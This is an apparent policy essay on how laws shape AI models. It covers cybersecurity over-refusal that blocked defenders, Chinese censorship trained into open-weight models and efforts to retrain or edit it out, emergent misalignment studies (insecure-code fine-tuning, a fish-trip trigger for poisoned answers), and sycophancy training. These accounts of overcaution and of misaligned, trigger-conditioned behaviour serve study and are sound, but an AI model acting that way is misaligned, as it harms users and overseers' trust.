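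All three models in the study date from 2024, so the percentages don't describe today's products, but the complaint has continued. After Fable 5 launched, Valentina Palmiotti, who leads offensive research at IBM's X-Force, said the model rejected anything even loosely related to cybersecurity, including a request to read a blog post. Another researcher, Matt Suiche, said that asking it to "write secure code" set off the safeguards (SC Media's *Mythos-level Fable model released to public*).

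Anthropic had reported that the safeguards triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions, but a practitioner quoted by SecurityBrief US encountered far more blocks in routine defensive work. Both accounts can be right. For example, if 2% of sessions involved security work and the safeguards triggered in 60% of those but only 3% of the rest, the overall rate would be about 4%, even though most security professionals would run into a block.

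Campbell and colleagues also worry that refusals help attackers, who can switch to models without safeguards while a company's defenders have to use approved ones. The argument is strongest for tasks that freely available models already do well. Blocking the newest abilities can still hinder attackers, at least until open-weight models catch up. The danger for defenders may grow as they hand work to AI agents, because an agent that is refused help during an attack might not rephrase the request or call a person.

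*A Content-Based Framework for Cybersecurity Refusal Decisions in Large Language Models* (Linder, Segal and colleagues, 2026) proposes judging each request instead of banning broad topics. A developer would weigh how much an answer adds to an attack, how dangerous and technically complex it is, how much it helps defence, and how often legitimate users need it. This approach would probably allow the request for secure code, but it is harder to apply to a working exploit, which may score high on both danger and defensive value.

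Anthropic concedes much of the criticism. It called Fable's safeguards "stricter than would be ideal" and said it had accepted false alarms to release the model sooner. Its *Expanding Project Glasswing* estimates that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and software maintainers will probably need the most advanced tools. In August the company made Mythos 5 available through its Claude Security product and announced a $35 million fund for securing open-source software (Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders*, 2026).

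Anthropic's main remedy is now verification. Its *Cyber Verification Program* (2026) lets individuals and organisations apply for a defensive tier, which covers work such as malware analysis and responding to attacks. Two higher tiers, open only to organisations, allow authorised attacks on systems to test them. Anthropic and the US government jointly review every application for the highest tier. The government therefore has a say in which testers of power grids and payment systems get the fullest access, including testers abroad, although no statute appears to require its involvement.

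Verification burdens defenders too. An individual needs a paid plan and a government photo ID, and may have to take a live selfie. Anthropic aims to decide on defensive access within two days and on the middle tier within two weeks, though high demand has slowed middle-tier decisions. Approved users may still get some refusals. A hospital that first applies after criminals have locked its files could wait two days for an answer.

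## China's content rules in openly released models

China's rules for chatbots come closer than any cybersecurity law to changing a shared model. They restrict what a chatbot may say about politics, and several Chinese developers publish the weights of models they trained under those rules. If a copy running in Oslo still won't discuss the Tiananmen Square crackdown, a narrow Chinese rule has probably helped change how the model behaves outside China.

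### What the rules demand

China's *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023) require services to uphold "the Core Socialist Values". They forbid content that incites the overthrow of the socialist system, harms the nation's image or undermines national unity, along with violence, obscenity and ethnic hatred. A provider that finds illegal content must stop generating it and correct the problem, for example by training the model further. California's chatbot laws, by contrast, let the company choose the method.

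The Measures bind anyone who offers generative AI to the public in mainland China, including through a developer interface. Services that could shape public opinion must also undergo a security assessment and file their algorithms with the authorities. Pan and Xu (2026) report in *Political censorship in large language models originating from China* that 238 services completed this process in 2024. The Measures exempt research and development that doesn't serve the mainland public, and they don't mention publishing model weights. A German company that runs a downloaded Chinese model for German customers has no duties under them.

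Since November 2025, a national standard, the Standardization Administration of China's *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025), has set out how to test a service. It lists 31 risks, beginning with violations of core socialist values. The provider must build a bank of at least 2,000 questions that together cover every language the service supports. Testers draw at least 1,000 of them, and at least 90% of the answers must be free of all 31 risks.

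Two further tests, each with at least 300 questions, measure refusals. In one, the model must refuse at least 95% of the questions, all of which it should refuse. In the other, it must refuse no more than 5% of questions it should answer. These include questions about China's political system, history and heroic martyrs, so to pass, a model must give acceptable answers on many political subjects rather than refuse everything about China.

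The standard's 90% test counts only what the model itself produces, before any other processing. Developers therefore can't use an output filter to help a model pass, which gives them a strong reason to build the rules into the weights. The standard also bars providers from using a source of training data if more than 5% of a sample from it is illegal or "unhealthy".

It is less clear how strictly officials apply these rules. The standard's American translators doubt that its toughest parts are enforceable while Chinese companies compete fiercely. DeepSeek and Alibaba Cloud helped draft the standard, so it may partly describe what they were already doing. But Pan and Xu describe an enforcement campaign from April to July 2025, after which the internet regulator reported that one developer, BaiChuan, had stopped using questionable data sources and that others had improved their filters.

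### What survives a download

*What a Model Refuses, a State Fears* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) points out that a downloaded model keeps any restrictions in its weights wherever it runs, but not those applied only in the developer's own service.

The clearest comparison between an official app and a downloaded copy involves Alibaba's QwQ-32B. In *R1dacted*, Naseh, Chaudhari and colleagues (2025) collected 10,030 English questions that DeepSeek's R1 model would not answer properly, excluding any that one of three American models flagged as unsafe. A downloaded copy of QwQ clearly refused only 13. The same model was much stricter in Alibaba's official web app, though the paper gives no rate. Most of QwQ's censorship was therefore applied by the web service, and users who downloaded the model largely avoided it.

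R1 was different because its published weights censored answers even without DeepSeek's app. In 97% of the 10,030 cases of censorship, it gave a stock answer favourable to China, and in the rest it refused to answer. The researchers picked these questions because they triggered censorship, so the results don't show how often R1 censors in general. They also wrote a more balanced set of 2,880 questions, 30 on each of 96 sensitive topics, and R1 censored every question on 66 of them.

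DeepSeek also has filters. In its official app, they interrupt or overwrite answers on sensitive topics, according to *Six misconceptions about large language models* (2026). *Information Suppression in Large Language Models* (2025) describes a test that sent 646 sensitive topics in Mandarin through DeepSeek's developer interface. For some, the interface returned only the error message "Content Exists Risk".

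A single product can restrict content through both its interface and the model itself. *InfoOps Bench* (2026) found that Kimi K3, from the Beijing company Moonshot AI, complied with prompts critical of China 64 percentage points less often than with benign political prompts. Moonshot's interface blocked 55 of the 200 critical prompts before the model could answer. Those blocks can account for at most 27.5 points of the gap, so the model's own refusals probably account for at least 36 points.

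DeepSeek also published six smaller models trained on R1's answers, and these censored no more than 0.3% of the 10,030 questions. The company apparently left nearly all censored answers out of the training examples. Perhaps it had less reason to make the small models comply if it didn't plan to offer them to the Chinese public itself.

### How Chinese and other models compare

Pan and Xu asked nine models 145 questions about Chinese politics, 100 times each. Liu and colleagues asked ten models for help with lawful, peaceful political activity, varying only the city names and the word for the government. The table adds two of the 19 models in *InfoOps Bench*.

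| Audit | Questions | Chinese models | American models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pan and Xu | 145, asked in Chinese | Refused 10% (ChatGLM) to 60% (BaiChuan); DeepSeek about 36% | Refused 0% to 2.8% |
| Liu and colleagues | 216, asked in English | Refused 86% about China and 24% about foreign places | Refused 23% about China and none about foreign places |
| *InfoOps Bench* | 200 critical of China, plus benign ones | DeepSeek V4 Flash complied with 18% of critical and 96% of benign prompts | Claude Opus 5 complied with 83% of critical and 70% of benign prompts |

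In one of Liu and colleagues' examples, Kimi offered a practical plan for a petition in a Canadian city. For Chinese cities, it declined and pointed the user towards official channels. American models also refused more often when a request concerned China, which no Chinese rule obviously explains. The gap in refusal rates was 62 points for Chinese models and 23 for American ones, so around 39 points are particular to the Chinese group.

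These tests mostly used the developers' interfaces, and Liu and colleagues counted blocks by a platform's filter as refusals, so their figures can't show how much of the behaviour would remain in a downloaded model. They note that the gap also appeared in their two open-weight models, but one of those was American and the gap was only about 15 points.

Counting refusals also misses false answers and answers that repeat the official line. In Pan and Xu's test, a Chinese model described Liu Xiaobo, the imprisoned winner of the Nobel Peace Prize, as a Japanese nuclear weapons scientist. CEIAS's *Chinese LLMs and the spillover effects of political alignment* reports that Kimi K2.5 brought Communist Party framing into answers about other countries. Asked how Australia views the international order, it praised China's peaceful development under the Party's leadership. On the ten most affected topics,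 24% of English answers and 59% of Mandarin answers contained significant framing of this kind.

These percentages depend heavily on which questions are asked. *Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues* (2025), which covered a wider range of social issues, found that DeepSeek refused about 2.5% of questions in English and 2.7% in Chinese. Refusals can be even rarer in business use. *Can Open-Weight Models Compete on Financial Text Comprehension?* (2026) found 18 refusals in 23,736 attempts by models from Chinese providers. Three DeepSeek models refused the same five questions about the state-owned company Kweichow Moutai, whose annual report quotes a speech by Xi Jinping.

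The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US Department of Commerce, has also tested these models. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* reports that DeepSeek's models repeated four times as many inaccurate or misleading Party narratives as American models did. CAISI has an interest in this result, because the evaluation is connected to a government plan to secure American leadership in AI, according to Digital Watch's *US AI models outperform Chinese rival DeepSeek*. The ratio also doesn't show how common such answers were in either group. But the academic audits found a difference in the same direction, and CAISI has also published a finding that is less convenient for the US government. According to NIST, Kimi K2 Thinking was highly censored in Chinese but relatively uncensored in English, Spanish and Arabic.

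### Training text or the rules?

A model could have picked up its slant from its training data even if no rule had covered chatbots. China has censored its internet for decades, and state media fill part of the gap. Waight, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *State Media Control Influences Large Language Models*, found that commercial models described China's leaders and institutions more favourably when asked in Chinese than in English. *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries* (2026) cites an experiment in which further training on Chinese state-coordinated media made models' answers more favourable to the government.

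This probably explains some of the favourable tone, particularly in Chinese, but it doesn't explain refusals well. A model trained on little text about an event should give a thin or mistaken answer, yet some models seem to contain the information they leave out. In one of QwQ's rare refusals, its written reasoning included the dates of the Tiananmen crackdown and the fact that many people had died. The reasoning then described the subject as too sensitive, and QwQ told the user it could not provide a summary.

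Comparing refusals across languages gives mixed evidence on whether training text is the main cause. If it were, the language of the question should matter more than who built the model. Pan and Xu found that every model refused more often in Chinese, but the difference between languages was much smaller than the difference between Chinese and non-Chinese models. CAISI found a much larger effect of language in Kimi K2 Thinking, which could come from Chinese training text or from a developer that concentrated its political training on Chinese.

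A model's weights can encode different answers for different languages, so the language of a question serves as a rough proxy for the user's location. Kimi gives fairly open answers to someone in Oslo who asks in English, while someone in Vancouver who asks in Mandarin gets answers closer to those the Chinese government wants.

Comparing versions of one model is more revealing. DeepSeek built R1 and its general model V3 on the same base model, so differences between them must come from later training. V3 censored 13% of the 10,030 questions that R1 had censored. Using only questions that R1 censored exaggerates the gap, but *Bilingual Bias in Large Language Models* (2026), which did not select its questions that way, found a difference in the same direction. On its ten-item test about Taiwan in Chinese, the earlier DeepSeek Chat scored five and R1 scored zero.

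In *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026) compared the internal activity of Qwen2.5, another Alibaba model, before and after post-training. The activity differed most on topics about China, a pattern they did not see in Meta's Llama 2. This fits the view that post-training introduced much of the behaviour, though it doesn't show that Alibaba intended it.

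Even a slant that clearly comes from post-training does not necessarily come from a law. *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models* (2025) placed three base models, including Qwen 2.5, near the centre of American politics. After post-training, all three were close to strong Democrats, although no government had required this shift.

The argument that the rules shaped the models therefore depends on how closely the models' behaviour matches the rules. Chinese models differ from others most on the subjects that the Measures restrict, and much less on the 30 milder topics in Pan and Xu's list. Pan and Xu tested a version of ChatGLM from before the Measures took effect, and it refused 10% of questions, while the later Chinese models refused 32% or more. They warn that ChatGLM's academic origins could also explain the difference, and that their study doesn't prove causation. The 2025 standard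 is too recent to have shaped R1, which came out that January, but the standard was based on a technical document from February 2024.

The rules probably led developers to train political restrictions into some models' weights. The evidence is stronger for refusals and stock answers than for a generally favourable tone. But QwQ shows that a developer could serve the Chinese market with a lightly restricted model and strict filters, at least before the standard took effect.

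### Training the behaviour out again

Perplexity, an American AI search company, tried to remove R1's censorship by training it further. It identified about 300 censored topics, built a set of 40,000 prompts in several languages and released the retrained model as R1-1776. Naseh and colleagues asked this model 10,030 questions and found no censored answers. Perplexity reported that it reasoned as well as the original.

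R1-1776's answers were not always accurate. Naseh and colleagues compared its answers to 600 of the questions with answers they got from the original R1 by working around its restrictions. Two OpenAI models acted as judges, and they rated the original R1 more accurate in 58% and 62.5% of cases. In one example, R1-1776 wrongly described the dissident Qin Yongmin as a student leader of the 1989 protests. AI judges make mistakes, but the result suggests that R1 already had much of the information and that retraining it to speak freely introduced some errors.

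The censorship can also return when a company compresses the model by storing each weight with fewer digits, a common way to make models cheaper to run. *Discovering Forbidden Topics in Language Models* (2025) found that a compressed copy of the smaller, 70-billion-parameter R1-1776 refused ten groups of topics that the uncompressed copy did not refuse. A Perplexity engineer confirmed that the company's own service had been running the compressed version. The retraining had apparently suppressed the old behaviour without erasing it, so anyone who relies on such a model has to test the exact copy they use.

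Other groups have removed R1's refusals by editing or deleting the weights most closely linked to censorship. According to *Six misconceptions about large language models*, these groups report that the edited models largely kept their benchmark scores. A well-funded company can therefore mostly remove a trained restriction. But R1 has nearly 700 billion parameters, and Naseh and colleagues consider retraining a model of that size beyond the means of academic researchers. A small business in Nairobi that downloads R1 will probably use it unmodified, and may not notice the restrictions until a customer asks about Taiwan.

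### Safety rules that stay behind

Safeguards required by a safety law can be lost in the same way that Alibaba's filters were when people downloaded QwQ. If a developer meets California's duty on self-harm with a classifier and then publishes the model's weights, downloaded copies don't include the classifier, nor do they include age checks, parental alerts or time limits. The developer's own app complies fully, but a teenager who uses someone else's app built on the same weights gets none of these protections unless that app's operator adds them.

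Training the safeguard into the weights helps, but R1-1776 shows that a determined company can remove a restriction with further training. The same method could remove a model's refusal to encourage self-harm.

Openly released models also lose text watermarks that are added during sampling. A developer could try to train the pattern into the weights instead, but later training could weaken it. Article 50 of the EU's AI Act requires providers of AI systems to mark their output, and a bare set of weights is arguably only a model, not a system. The Act's exemption for free and open-source systems doesn't extend to Article 50. A start-up in Lisbon that offers a chatbot built on downloaded weights must therefore ensure that the chatbot's output is marked, even if the original developer provided no way to do so.

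California's AI Transparency Act, passed in 2024, covers images, video and audio. A provider that licenses its system must require the customer, by contract, to keep the system's ability to add hidden marks. If the provider learns that a customer has removed this ability, it must revoke the licence within 96 hours. A 2025 amendment, AB 853, bars websites that offer models for download, from 2027, from knowingly providing a system that fails to add the required marks.

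These duties work best when the provider can cut a customer off. If a company uses the model through a developer interface, the provider can end its access by revoking its licence. If the company has downloaded the weights, it loses only the legal right to use them, and the unmarked copy keeps working.

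## Whether a narrow change stays narrow once it is trained into a model

Some Chinese developers trained political restrictions into their models' weights, where one change can affect every answer. A developer that complies with a narrow law this way may also change the model's answers on subjects the law doesn't mention. Researchers study this by training a model on one narrow kind of example and testing it on other subjects.

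### How one update reaches other answers

A model has no separate compartment for each behaviour. The same weights produce its homework help, its refusals and its jokes. To train in a rule, a developer can minimise a combined loss, a number that falls as the model's answers get closer to the ones the developer wants:

$$L(\theta) = L_{\text{general}}(\theta) + \lambda L_{\text{rule}}(\theta)$$

Here θ is the model's weights. The general loss measures errors on ordinary examples, whose answers the developer wants to keep. The rule's loss measures errors on examples of the required behaviour, such as honest feedback on a child's poem. The factor λ sets how much the rule counts. At zero the rule has no effect on training, and at a high value training improves compliance even if ordinary answers get worse.

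Suppose a training step changes the weights by Δθ to improve the feedback on poems. The model's score *s* for some other answer then changes by roughly

$$\Delta s \approx \nabla s(\theta) \cdot \Delta\theta$$

where ∇*s*(θ) lists how sensitive that score is to each weight. In a toy model with two weights, say the step lowers the first by 0.2 and the second by 0.1. An answer with sensitivities of 1 and 0 loses 0.2 points. An answer with sensitivities of −1 and 2 doesn't move at all, because the two effects cancel out.

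A narrow change can therefore spread through shared weights, but it won't necessarily do so. It is more likely to spread from one request to another when the model represents the two similarly. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, compared models' internal activity before and after narrow training. The more a model's representations of the training and test prompts overlapped, the more similarly training shifted them.

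The general loss helps prevent unwanted spread, but mainly in answers that resemble its examples. If those examples include no medical questions, the formula does not directly penalise changes in medical answers.

### Insecure code and emergent misalignment

The best-known experiment on unwanted spread is Betley, Tan and colleagues' *Emergent Misalignment* (2025). They further trained OpenAI's GPT-4o on about 6,000 programming requests, each answered with insecure code and no warning that it was insecure. The model then gave harmful answers to questions unrelated to programming, including praise for Nazis and dangerous medical advice.

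How often this happened depended on the questions. Schreiber and Goldstein (2026) report in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* that Betley's team found misaligned answers 20% of the time on eight questions, which the team had picked after seeing that they produced interesting behaviour. The rate was 6% on 48 questions chosen in advance.

Training on secure code did not have this effect. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) recounts that the broad misalignment also largely disappeared when users in the training examples requested the insecure code for a security course. The model apparently learned from the assistant's undisclosed bad conduct, not just from the code.

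In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) found the same spread after training models on bad advice in eight fields, including health, law and car maintenance. After training on wrong advice about cars, GPT-4o suggested robbing a bank to a user who needed money quickly. The researchers also found a pattern of activity inside the model they called a "toxic persona". Strengthening it made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and weakening it suppressed misalignment in the retrained models.

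On this account, narrow training strengthens a character the model already knows. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* supports this with a direct test, in which blocking, during training, a set of internal patterns tied to the character cut misaligned answers from 27.7% to zero. Adding the patterns to an untouched model raised the rate to as much as 45.4%. The character may come from fiction. In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) searched a million web documents and linked the patterns to recurring stories about villains and domination.

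*Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026) describes two rivals to this explanation, one based on the intent that the examples imply and the other on properties of the training process. Its tests of eight models and 13 training sets show that two models can misbehave at the same overall rate but in quite different ways. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) found the effect brittle and sensitive to superficial features of the examples.

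The effect is also far from universal. Schreiber and Goldstein reproduced it in GPT-4o, but only two of the 12 open-weight models they tested showed it consistently, and both had more than 200 billion parameters. The leading chatbots probably run on large models too, so these results offer little reassurance to the companies behind them.

### Whether developers can limit the spread

Schreiber and Goldstein found that models usually learned to write insecure code before they became misaligned. In five of the seven training runs that led to misalignment, stopping early prevented the misalignment while the model kept at least 90% of the new skill. Further training on good examples also seems to help. In tests by Wang and colleagues at OpenAI, only 200 good examples were enough to suppress the misalignment fully.

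These repairs can be less complete than they look. Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional misalignment*, mixed insecure code with ordinary helpful conversations. Even when 90% of the mixture was insecure code, GPT-4o gave misaligned answers to the standard questions less than 0.4% of the time. But when a system prompt told the model to format its answers like code, it gave misaligned answers 22.3% of the time, even with only 20% insecure code in the mixture. Training on 10,000 good examples afterwards did not remove this effect.

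A developer that trains a model to follow a legal duty and then runs only its usual tests could miss a side effect in the same way. To catch it, the developer would also have to test requests that resemble the new training examples.

Few laws would require a developer to train a model on anything like insecure code, so these experiments are better evidence of how narrow training changes other behavior than of how large a law's side effects are likely to be. The experiment by Mushtaq, Ramakrishna and colleagues is closer to what a narrow rule might require.

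### Changing refusals on one subject

In *From Narrow Unlearning to Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Mushtaq and colleagues trained two small models to stop refusing requests on one subject, then measured refusals on others. A developer might want such a change in a version for security professionals. The table gives the results for one of the models, Mistral-7B. For the last column, the training also included examples of refusals on other subjects, which served the same purpose as the general loss in the formula.

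| Share of requests refused | Before | Cybersecurity refusals removed | Public-safety refusals removed | Same, with examples to preserve other refusals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity | 67% | 6% | 10% | 70% |
| Public safety | 94% | 64% | 37% | 41% |
| Bias | 97% | 95% | 40% | 57% |
| Privacy | 28% | 28% | 10% | 18% |
| Toxicity | 100% | 99% | 97% | 94% |

The cybersecurity change stayed fairly narrow, although it also greatly reduced public-safety refusals. The public-safety change spread to most other subjects. Mushtaq and colleagues found a matching pattern inside the original model, where public safety overlapped with nearly every other subject and cybersecurity overlapped mainly with public safety. A developer could check for such overlaps before making a change to predict where it will spread.

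The extra examples fully restored cybersecurity refusals but recovered less than a third of the refusals lost on bias. Training on such examples can therefore limit the spread without stopping it. However, these results come from removing refusals, while most safety laws require more caution.

### When models decline harmless requests

Training a model to be more cautious can also make it refuse harmless requests that resemble dangerous ones, which is called over-refusal. Someone who asks how to kill a frozen computer program might get a warning about violence.

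Mushtaq and colleagues' results suggest that necessary and unnecessary refusals can share a cause. Their other model, Qwen-7B, refused 51.5% of a set of harmless prompts before they removed its public-safety refusals and 10.5% afterward. If a developer strengthened such a model's public-safety refusals to comply with a safety law, unnecessary refusals would probably rise too, although the experiment didn't test this.

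Current models do much better than these two. *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models* (2026) tested six models on 7,664 prompts from ten public test sets and found that the classic over-refusal sets now reveal few errors. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that Astra handles harmful requests more safely than GPT-5.6 and is also less likely to refuse harmless ones or add judgmental caveats. OpenAI ran these tests itself, but they suggest that making a model safer doesn't have to make it refuse more harmless requests.

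Specialised work is a harder test, as the students defending live computer systems found. *RefusalBench* (2026) tests 19 models on 141 biology research prompts. It adds 15 prompts that a model should refuse, because a low refusal rate can reflect either good judgement or missing safeguards. It also counts blocks by the platform hosting a model as refusals, so its scores partly measure the platform as well as the model.

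The definition of a refusal also matters. *Refuse without Refusal* (2026) had its human raters count an answer as a refusal if it seemed helpful but withheld the main information, or if it dwelt on risks and never addressed the question. A test that checks only for "I can't help with that" would miss both.

To find out whether a law had caused over-refusal, a tester would need to ask a model the same harmless questions before and after the developer trained it to follow the rule. For California's duty on self-harm, these could include a nurse's question about overdoses or a novelist's question about a character's suicide.

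### Training a model to follow two policies

A developer can try to keep a rule from spreading by training the model to apply it only in certain contexts. *Controllable Safety Alignment* (2024) explored whether one model could follow different written safety settings. With only instructions and examples in the prompt, a finished Llama model remained too restrictive, and a version with less safety training often ignored the settings.

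Training on the condition itself works better. *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) attached a label to each training prompt and rewarded the model for following it. In an experiment on bias, the model followed the labels more consistently than one trained with shuffled labels.

Models can also learn to change their behavior under conditions nobody intended. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4o on recipes, 20% of which were fish dishes with a poisonous ingredient. The model answered ordinary questions normally, but when a user mentioned being bored on a fishing trip, 8.7% of its answers were misaligned, compared with none for a road trip. A model trained to treat teenagers differently might likewise treat a parent as a teenager because of signs of youth, such as a question about algebra homework. This is an inference from the fish experiment, and OpenAI's published tests don't show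 whether it happens.

OpenAI's policy for under-18s is the main working example of a conditional policy. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026), an August system card, the company trains the model with extra safety data for teenagers and sets stricter limits for them on subjects such as eating disorders. The card was OpenAI's first to include separate under-18 tests. The table converts the scores from these tests into error rates, the share of answers that broke the standard for teenagers.

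| Subject | GPT-5.5 Instant, June 2026 | GPT-5.6 Sol, August 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Eating disorders | 36.5% | 19.2% |
| Age-restricted goods and dangerous activities | 27.5% | 13.5% |
| Gore | 16.8% | 12.8% |
| Emotional reliance | 6.3% | 7.9% |
| Sexual content | 3.8% | 2.9% |
| Self-harm | 2.3% | 1.3% |

OpenAI built these tests from especially difficult conversations, so the errors are much rarer in everyday use. It also reports that the differences between the models were not statistically significant. In September it built the under-18 policy into Astra's post-training, and Astra scored better than GPT-5.6 Sol in all six categories.

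These scores measure how well each model follows the policy for teenagers. They compare two models rather than two age groups, so they don't show whether the training changed answers for adults. A better test would be to send identical prompts from an adult's account and a teenager's, then repeat the adult's prompts on a version of the model without the under-18 training.

The Astra card now applies at least one related rule to users of any age, stating that the model should not encourage exclusive or dependency-forming relationships. In October 2025, OpenAI had already reported that an update raised GPT-5's score on difficult conversations about emotional reliance from 0.507 to 0.976, in a test not split by age. Newsom signed California's Adam's Law, which requires something similar only for children, almost a year after that update.

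A conditional policy also depends on recognising the users it applies to. If age prediction identified 90% of teenagers and the model then followed the policy in 92% of their difficult conversations, about 83% of all teenagers' difficult conversations would get the intended treatment. The real share is unknown, and Common Sense Media points out that this is particularly true for teenagers who are logged out or gave a false age.

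### Classifiers that read a written policy

Developers can keep a policy out of the main model by applying it with a separate classifier. OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss-safeguard, for example, classifies content according to a written policy in its prompt. In March 2026 OpenAI published a set of teen safety policies for it, covering subjects such as graphic violence, harmful body ideals and romantic roleplay (OpenAI's *Helping developers build safer AI experiences for teens*, 2026). A developer can use these policies to filter a chatbot's messages as they appear or to analyse the messages later.

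When a law changes, the developer edits the policy text without changing either model's weights. It could use one policy for California and another for Portugal. This keeps the change from spreading to the main model's other behavior, though the classifier can still make mistakes. The announcement gives no error rates, but OpenAI warns that unclear policies can lead to gaps, inconsistent enforcement or overly broad filtering.

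OpenAI's set does not cover flattery. One of the company's outside advisers, everyone.ai, wrote a separate policy on the more closely related subjects of exclusivity and overreliance. Flattery would probably be harder for a classifier to detect than gore, since telling whether praise for a child's poem is flattery requires judging how good the poem is.

### Removing a subject from the training data

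Filtering the training data changes the model more deeply than any of these methods. O'Brien and colleagues trained models on data without weapons-related biology. These models resisted long attempts to restore the knowledge, yet showed no clear decline in unrelated abilities. They could still use dangerous information supplied in the prompt, so a chatbot with a search tool might find what its training had left out. The filter also covered only a small, specialised part of biology. A broader filter, such as Rathi and Radford's on medicine, removes far more useful knowledge.

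Filtering training data is better suited to removing facts than to changing how a model behaves, so it would be a poor way to prevent flattery or emergent misalignment. For example, a developer that removed stories about villains might get a model that is worse at recognising malice.

### A duty not to flatter minors

To meet the duty in Adam's Law on flattering children, a developer might first instruct the model to give measured feedback whenever the system estimates that a user is under 18. A fifteen-year-old in Fresno would then get a frank opinion of her short story, while a pensioner in Lisbon would get the same praise for his memoirs as before, unless the system wrongly estimated that he was under 18.

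Now suppose the developer finds the age estimates unreliable and trains the model to flatter nobody. The pensioner gets franker feedback too, probably including on his business plan, because narrow training tends to spread across subjects when the task stays the same. Askin, Ustaomeroglu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods*, trained models to misbehave on one combination of subject and task, such as medical advice. The misbehaviour spread more to the same task on other subjects than to other tasks on the same subject, so the summaries he requests might change less.

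A less obvious risk is that the model becomes stubborn. Flattery is one form of sycophancy, the tendency to please users at the expense of good judgement. Another is giving in to a user's false claims, which relies on some of the same mechanisms as accepting a justified correction. In Shapira, Cheng and Orgad's *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (2026), Claude Opus 5 adopted users' suggested answers less often than Claude Sonnet 5 did (21% versus 78% of the time), but it also adopted suggestions less often when they came from a source described as reliable (27% versus 98%).

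That comparison involves two different models, so training against sycophancy may not explain the gap. *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating* (Ma, Zou and colleagues, 2026) tested such training directly on four small open-weight models and four sets of questions. The training made the models less likely to give in to unsupported pressure in 12 of the 16 combinations. In nine of those 12, the models also became less willing to accept at least one form of real evidence. In the worst case, Llama 3.1 gave in to pressure 33 percentage points less often but accepted a correct reference note 54 points less often. But on another set of questions, the same model improved on both.

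These results suggest that the pensioner could find the chatbot harder to correct, even when he quotes his medicine's leaflet. This is an inference, because both studies measured agreement with factual claims, not praise. A conditional policy may have the same drawback for teenagers. Shapira and colleagues found that system prompts against sycophancy also made models less responsive to reliable sources, and that the declines in sycophancy and responsiveness were closely correlated.

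Refusals of harmful requests may change less. In *Less Sycophancy, Stronger Refusal?*, Wang, Zou and Wu (2026) trained three models on flattering answers, with and without a technique that limits how much flattery the weights absorb. In the largest model, the technique cut flattery by 62%, but refusals of direct harmful requests rose by only 2.1%. When the user pressed for compliance, a selected version refused 41% more often than the model trained without the technique.

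| What changes for an adult | Conditional policy | Training for everyone | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Praise for weak work | No intended change, unless the system misjudges their age | Less praise | Inferred from the aim of each method |
| Acceptance of a well-supported correction | Probably no change | May fall | Measured for factual claims, inferred for flattery |
| Refusal of a direct harmful request | Probably no change | Probably little change | Measured in experiments that limited learned flattery, inferred for ordinary chatbots |
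| Refusal under pressure from the user | Probably no change | May become firmer | Same experiments, same inference |

A developer that chose to train the change into the model for all users could add examples of justified corrections to the general loss, so that the model learned both to resist pressure and to accept evidence. Ma and colleagues tried this. It reduced the conflict between the two goals, but in seven of the 16 cases the models still failed to improve on both.

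## Whether a patchwork of narrow laws makes models safer

Training a model to follow one narrow rule can change its answers on other subjects, and developers now have many such rules to follow. The safety this patchwork adds depends on how compatible the rules are and which dangers they leave out.

### Arguments for and against a patchwork

Supporters of narrow laws argue that legislators can agree on a single harm while broader rules stall. For example, the EU's 2026 amendments to the AI Act postponed the rules for stand-alone high-risk systems, such as hiring software, by 16 months, but banned AI systems that make sexual deepfakes. The ban took effect eleven months after the Grok scandal. Parliament approved the package by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2026).

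Narrow bills can fail too. California's governor vetoed AB 1064, which dealt only with children's chatbots, but signed SB 53, which covers the most capable models in general. AB 1064 could have kept a popular product from its users, while SB 53 mostly requires developers to publish plans and report incidents. A bill's strictness may affect its chances of becoming law as much as its breadth does.

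Places also borrow from each other's laws, as Crum's theory of experimentalist governance predicts. According to the Assembly privacy committee's analysis of SB 1119, the bill that became Adam's Law, two groups wanted California to adopt parts of a chatbot bill that had recently passed in New York. New York's bill had built on the language of AB 1064. But lawmakers were copying each other's wording before anyone had measured its effects. TechNet, a technology trade group, objected that there was "no empirical record" of how California's earlier chatbot law, SB 243, was working. Companies' first annual reports under that law are not due until July 2027.

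A strict local rule can also become the default. Forlini reports that OpenAI's Ann O'Leary said Adam's Law would "set the standard for AI youth safety". The different reach of Claude's and ChatGPT's text watermarks shows that this doesn't happen reliably.

The last argument for a patchwork is that its audits and incident reports build skills useful for other risks. *The EU's Real AI Leverage Is Making Compliance the Path of Least Resistance* (Christoph, 2026) describes how this could work for the most capable models. Tests produce claims about risk, documents let other regulators check those claims, and incident reports reveal what the tests missed. Someone who learns to measure how often a chatbot flatters children could probably apply the same methods to other behaviour. But Christoph notes that qualified evaluators are few, so child-safety audits could take up their time before the audits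 bring more people into the field. The audits may also go to people with different skills. California's accountants argued that AI assurance was already part of their profession and asked for an exemption from the bill's audit rules.

Opponents say a patchwork creates conflicting duties. In 2025 OpenAI argued that state rules would cause confusion and burden companies, and its policy chief, Chris Lehane, called for "a strong, national approach". TechNet adds that fixed rules, such as a two-hour daily limit, replace a company's own assessment of its product's risks. A company might then focus on the harms a law lists and neglect others. Startups worry most about the cost.

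### Whether one model can satisfy several laws

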